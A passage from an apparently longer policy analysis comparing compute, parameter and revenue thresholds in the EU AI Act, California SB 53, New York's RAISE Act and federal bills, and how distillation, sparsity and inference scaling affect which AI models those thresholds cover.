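A company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know whether it takes on a provider's duties. The guidelines' usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For ordinary further training, in which the developer updates all the parameters, N appears on both sides and cancels out:

6 × N × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × N × (original tokens)

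new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat models equally whatever their size. If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute, as the Commission acknowledges. If the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for the R1 students averaged 10,000 tokens, each pass covered 8 billion tokens. For a model originally trained on 18 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 6 trillion, or 750 times as many. The one-third test would therefore not have made DeepSeek a provider of the modified models, although the fine-tuning greatly improved their mathematics. The Commission could still find that such a modification had changed the model's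 capabilities significantly, since the test is only indicative.

The rules on distillation also exclude most of the teacher model's compute from the student's total. Suppose the 8 billion tokens came from R1. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating them would have taken about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold if the text is private. The compute used to train R1's base model, more than 5,000 times as much, does not count.

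### California's two tests

In the United States, 10²⁶ operations first appeared as a reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which also contained the "tens of billions" parameter figure. In 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) combined 10²⁶ operations with a cost test. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's targets as models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

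The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has started training such a model, and has used or intends to use that much compute, is a frontier developer, so the law can apply before the model exists. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

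All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours.

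The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must also:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- summarize their risk assessments when they release a model
- report regularly to the state on risks from using their models internally

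A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a model as powerful as the largest companies' models and face only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be needed.

### New York's distillation clause

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was meant to cover distilled models as well as the models they were distilled from. The legislature then replaced the whole article with the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which dropped the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

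| | First version, 2025 | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered if its compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
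| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The distillation clause would have covered only the most expensive student models. If an H100 processor rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its full speed, as the Commission assumes, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The teacher also had to be a frontier model in its own right. R1's training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the clause would not have covered any of its six students. Still, it was the only one of these rules that could cover a model because of its teacher.

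Dropping the cost test fixed another weakness, because the price of processors doesn't affect which models the final version covers. At $2 per processor-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $112 million. If the price fell to $1.50, the same training run would cost $84 million, and an equally capable model would fall outside the 2025 definition.

New York's final RAISE Act largely copies California's law, with the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists some differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, exempts academic research at universities, and requires large developers to register with a new state office and help pay for it.

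Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but also requires large developers to undergo an annual outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the revenue test at $500 million and notes that many of the duties begin only in 2028.

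### Who can change the number

Whether a threshold can keep up with new training methods depends partly on who has the power to move it:

| Law or bill | Threshold | Further test | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Exceptions in both directions | The Commission |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Type of output | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | The legislature |
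| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending on AI | An official, upwards only |

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The Commission can also add benchmarks, and can revise its own guidelines whenever it sees a need.

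South Korea also sets its threshold outside the statute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP.

California's legislators considered a similar power and removed it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. New York's office will recommend updates starting in 2028. It can write detailed rules and add reporting requirements, but the law gives it no explicit power to change the threshold.

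Two federal proposals build on the state laws. Under the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside organizations would assess the largest developers. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, a summary of the bill, describes two groups above the 10²⁶ threshold. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded company with little to sell yet, which California's revenue test misses.

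An under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would help if training runs grew and the law began to cover ordinary models needlessly. If better methods made smaller training runs dangerous, only Congress could lower them.

The other proposal, a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, mostly follows the state definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it adds a revenue threshold even for the basic category of frontier developers, so a company with little revenue could avoid the duties altogether. Beyer's H.R. 8094 is the only one of these federal bills that still uses a parameter count.

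### Reasons on record and reasons to infer

Only the European Commission has explained in any detail why it prefers compute to a parameter count. Compute combines the numbers of parameters and training examples in one figure, so a single threshold can replace separate ones for model size and data. Providers can also estimate it fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability but the most suitable one at present, and may add benchmarks later. It rejected a list of required capabilities because general-purpose models differ too much for such a list to be precise.

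The American laws contain no such comparison. In its findings, California's legislature says the law should continue to cover the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. The law's instructions for future updates favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A parameter count meets these three criteria about as well as compute does, so they don't explain why legislators chose compute. Legislators probably thought compute tracked capability better, but this is an inference.

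California probably took the 10²⁶ threshold and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" in SB 53 from the executive order, and New York probably took them from California for the RAISE Act. Neither state has published a calculation showing that models become dangerous at that threshold.

The California State Assembly analysis lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with the removal of a requirement for independent audits. This explains why the bill became narrower, but it isn't evidence that a developer with $400 million in revenue poses less risk than a larger one. New York's distillation clause probably disappeared because the legislature adopted California's definitions, which had no equivalent.

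### Where the parameter count remains

In the EU, providers still have to disclose parameter counts. The European Commission lists a model's architecture and parameters among the technical details that providers must give to companies building on the model. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, includes a model documentation form where providers enter the total number of parameters rather than the active count. A provider who argues that its model is not among the most advanced is also strongly advised to state its parameter count.

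These rules partly solve the problem of closed models, whose sizes outsiders can only guess. The EU's AI Office can request the technical documentation, but the public can't. Providers of open-source models can avoid some documentation duties if they publish the models' parameters, which anyone can then count. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

California and New York require less. A frontier developer's public report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but it need not include the model's size or training compute. Both laws define a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which is much narrower than the Massachusetts bill's definition. But they use the term to address the theft of weights, and neither requires a count of them.

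Parameter counts are more useful as a disclosure than as a threshold, because a regulator can combine them with other information. The AI Office can estimate a dense model's training compute as 6ND, where N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens, and compare the result with the provider's estimate.

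## Whether the replacements avoid the same failures

Training compute, the main trigger in all four laws just described, fixes only some of the problems with parameter counts. It accounts for over-training and treats sparse models more consistently. But quantizing a finished model doesn't change its training compute, and distillation barely changes it.

### Training compute against the four mechanisms

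| Mechanism | Effect on parameter count | Effect on training compute | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-training | None | Rises with every extra token | Can rank a small model above an equally good larger one |
| Sparsity | Depends on whether total or active parameters count | Depends on active parameters and tokens | Ranks efficient sparse models too low |
| Quantization after training | None | None | Same figure for a good 4-bit model and a useless 2-bit one |
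| Distillation | None | Small, unless the law counts the teacher's compute | Misses most of what the teacher contributed |

In the section on training for longer, the over-trained model with 20 billion parameters took more compute to train than the one with 70 billion to reach the same predicted loss. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore cover only the smaller model, whereas a threshold of 50 billion parameters would cover only the larger one.

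A compute-optimal model with 20 billion parameters takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of what the 70-billion-parameter model took. Judging the small model by its parameter count would therefore underrate it by a factor of 12 in compute, while judging it by its compute would overrate it by a factor of 3.3. Overrating is the smaller mistake, and it is also safer because it tends to bring an over-trained model under the law.

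A compute threshold avoids the dispute over whether to count total or active parameters, because an idle expert performs no operations. But a sparse model can be more capable than a dense one for the same training compute, as Ling-mini-beta was. A developer can therefore improve a model and stay below the threshold by adding experts without activating more of them at once, just as with a threshold on active parameters.

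DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case of a strong model falling below a compute threshold. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for the most advanced models. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though Llama's training compute was nearly four times the threshold. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used. Sparse models may cross the threshold as companies make them larger. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross it at about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly the number Moonshot AI used for K2.

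Compute is no better than parameter count at accounting for quantization, because neither measures how much ability a quantized model keeps or how many more people can run it.

Compute thresholds fail worst on distillation. One pass over the 8 billion tokens assumed earlier for the R1 students would add less than 0.05% to the compute of a base model trained on 18 trillion tokens. Compute may even rank the two methods in Alibaba's comparison wrongly, since distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the processor hours.

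Counting the teacher's compute can still leave a distilled model below the threshold. If the base model of the 32-billion-parameter R1 student had trained on 18 trillion tokens, adding all of DeepSeek-V3's training compute would give a total of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ + 3.3 × 10²⁴ = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The rule could also cover too many models. With a teacher above 10²⁶ FLOP, every student would be over the threshold, including a tiny model trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers. A law that counted the teacher's compute would need a second condition to exclude such models, like the $5 million minimum in New York's abandoned clause.

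### A first filter, or a false sense of security

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter that only selects models for a closer look. Other laws work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the risk in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

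They also value compute because it tracks the cost of training. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 processor, they estimate that a 10²⁶ training run costs about $70 million and a 10²⁵ run about $7 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. A parameter threshold exempts them less reliably, since a large model trained on little text can be cheap to train. This protection weakens over time because the amount of computation available per dollar on machine-learning processors doubles about every 2.1 years.

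The models such a filter misses are a smaller problem in the EU than in California or New York, because the European Commission can designate models individually, while the two states' laws give regulators no such power. The Commission could apply the stricter duties to DeepSeek-V3 if it made a case for doing so, but California would need new legislation to classify it as a frontier model.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She points out that none of the policies she examined justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. She also notes that two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training.

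Her most concrete example is the lower threshold of 10²³ operations that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but did not seem clearly riskier than earlier models. Developers could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Some of Hooker's evidence is stronger against parameter counts than against compute. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years, but over-training, which increases compute without adding parameters, may explain part of that gain. She also cites Llama 3 8B, which easily beats Falcon 180B. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, so Falcon has 22 times the parameters but only about five times the training compute. Compute still ranks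 the weaker model higher, but by a much smaller margin.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role that compute thresholds play in actual laws. They also argue that the link between compute and risk will probably weaken gradually. The EU's 2025 guidelines have since addressed many of her complaints about measurement, including how to treat sparse models and synthetic data.

Much of the disagreement depends on which models a threshold is supposed to find. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. Hooker's examples mostly concern smaller models that catch up later. Both can be right, in which case a fixed threshold would catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss many of those that acquire it later.

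Governor Newsom raised the second worry in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (September 29, 2024), which rejected the California bill. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

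Newsom said that any such law must rest on evidence, but he named no small model that had proved dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 came out three months later, with a published training cost of $5.6 million. It shows that a capable model can fall far below the bill's compute and cost thresholds, but not that such a model is dangerous. Newsom's point about high-risk settings is a weaker objection to compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler agree that harms such as biased hiring depend on how people use a model, and would leave such harms to separate rules on use.

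A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold and no test of how a model is used. It mainly requires disclosure and reporting, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm. This fits the view that a crude trigger is more acceptable when it sets off lighter duties, but the law still leaves out smaller models, which is the gap he had complained about.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out between the two bills, found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It described thresholds based on test results or observed harm as promising but hard to apply. These are expert judgements, and the working group did not test the triggers against one another.

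### Compute spent after training

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the operations a model uses to answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why this could break the whole approach. Earlier studies suggest that using ten times the inference compute on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. He turns this into a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

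effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP runs with 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference compute, the rule implies that it performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it performs like a model above California's. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3 would need only about five times the usual inference compute to match a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

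Several things limit this effect. Ord notes that many methods plateau, after which more inference compute brings no improvement. The gains are largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where people also need a long time to think. The user also pays for the extra compute with every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. A small group could afford this for a few important tasks, but serving millions of people this way would be very expensive.

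The point at which extra inference compute stops helping has been moving up. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, and performance was still rising. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that extra inference did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made later ones much better at using it. The paper also describes gains from the software around a model. For instance, an agent for cyberattacks can combine better tools with many repeated attempts.

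Heim and Koessler expected that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations of training compute. The best evidence against this expectation in this area is OpenAI's o3 result and the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, in which small over-trained models won by making more attempts. Neither compares a model just below a legal threshold with one above it, so the 10²⁴ example is still an extrapolation from a rule of thumb.

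A legislator can't easily add inference compute to the threshold, because it varies with the user and the task, so the same model could be below the threshold in one use and above it in another. Ord suggests keeping 10²⁶ for all models and adding a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of extra inference. This would cover R1. But as more developers train their models this way, the lower figure would become the only one that mattered, and the law would cover many more models.

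The EU's rules already count inference compute used to generate private training text, so that is less of a problem. Compute thresholds still miss what happens after release, as parameter thresholds do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training compute is still useful for initial screening but can't support a whole system of regulation.

### A fixed number ages in two directions

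The compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. Ord cites an estimate that training a model at the level of GPT-4 becomes about four times cheaper each year. If processors' performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, cheaper processors account for a factor of about 1.4, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of about 2.9. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2026.

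The densing law implies that the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10.8 a year, so a compute threshold seems to go out of date more slowly than a parameter threshold. Over-training is probably part of the reason, since it lets a smaller model reach the same score without reducing training compute. The comparison is rough because the rates for parameters and compute both come from fitted trends and depend on the benchmarks chosen.

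Falling requirements are a reason to lower a threshold. But training runs are also growing, by about five times a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI, which pushes more models over any fixed number and is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, set aside 30% to 40% of it for training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table shows the median and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results:

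| Models | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total so far | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total so far | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar figure with a different method. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition.

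These forecasts have barely been tested. Kumar and Manning found that their ranges contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from the same years. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models estimated to be above 10²⁵ and 22 more that might be. The count of 33 is close to the midpoint between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI had already counted 30 when the forecast came out. The list ends too early to confirm the figures for 2026.

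The list also gives reason to doubt that outsiders can check compute accurately. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When developers publish too little, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times the true figure. A cloud company or a regulator with access to the developer's records could do much better, but the public often knows no more about a closed model's compute than about its size.

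Linking the threshold to the largest training run so far would keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady, at about 15 a year in the forecast. A rising threshold makes sense if the law is meant to address abilities nobody has seen before. But if the law is meant to address a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, raising the threshold would exempt models that are still just as dangerous after larger ones appear.

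Hooker proposes another moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year. This would also limit the number of models covered, but a developer planning a training run couldn't know where the percentile would fall.

Regulators have done little about either kind of ageing so far. Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews and a procedure for adjusting the EU's threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the European Commission had not committed to one. Observers expected tens more models to cross the threshold in the following months.

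The laws are too new for anyone to measure how well their triggers work. The Commission gained its powers to inspect models and restrict their sale only in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and New York's law is not yet in force.

Enforcement will depend partly on how many staff there are for each model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers began. If the median forecast is right, that is about one person for every two models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. Some of those models are not sold in the EU, so the workload may be lighter.

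### Capability tests, company size and combinations

Three alternatives to relying on compute alone have serious support. The table applies the five tests from the start to each of them:

| Test | Capability evaluations | Size of the developer | Compute with a second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the risk | Best of the three | Loosely | Better than compute alone |
| Known early | No | Yes | The compute part is |
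| Outsiders can check it | Only with access to the model | Yes, from accounts | Partly |
| Hard to game | No | Fairly, if affiliates count | Depends on how the triggers combine |
| Stays valid | Tests need replacing | Fairly well | Needs regular review |

Capability evaluations deal with all four mechanisms because they test the finished model. A distilled or sparse model's score reflects what it can do, and a 2-bit version of a model scores worse than a 4-bit version. But the score also depends on the tester. A legal threshold of 60% on MMLU-Pro would cover Qwen's 2-billion-parameter model only if the tester let it reason before answering.

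Developers would also have a reason to choose the less demanding procedure. Heim and Koessler add that a model's abilities can't be reliably forecast before training, so a law that used only evaluations couldn't require precautions during training, such as protection against theft.

A threshold relative to other models may also cover too few systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that such a definition could cover very few systems if progress slows. It also warns that a model with poor general scores may still be dangerous in one field, for instance because of unusual training data.

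One attempt to combine the two approaches, "effective compute", adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method reaches a given score with a quarter of the operations, each of its operations counts as four. This would correct some of the error for DeepSeek-V3, but someone has to choose the score and the older model to compare with, and the result is known only after training. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

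In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Once a company is covered, it doesn't matter whether its next model is sparse, over-trained or distilled. The company knows its duties before training starts, and officials can check its revenue or spending in accounts it already keeps.

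A rule based on the developer's size would miss a small firm that distilled a large firm's model, however capable the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considered general thresholds based on the developer undesirable for now. SB 53 still uses one, but only to decide which developers above the compute threshold have the heavier duties.

Combined triggers can close some of these gaps if the second trigger can add models as well as exclude them. California's revenue test can only exempt developers from the heavier duties, while the Commission can designate models and so cover a capable one with modest compute.

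The number of users matters for a different kind of risk. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because flaws such as biased answers become a problem for society when very many people rely on the model. A developer can't know this figure before release, and the users of a freely downloadable model are hard to count.

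Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to select which models developers must test, then using the test results to choose the safeguards those models need. But developers would not have to test a model below the compute threshold, like DeepSeek-V3, unless the regulator could also order tests of such models.
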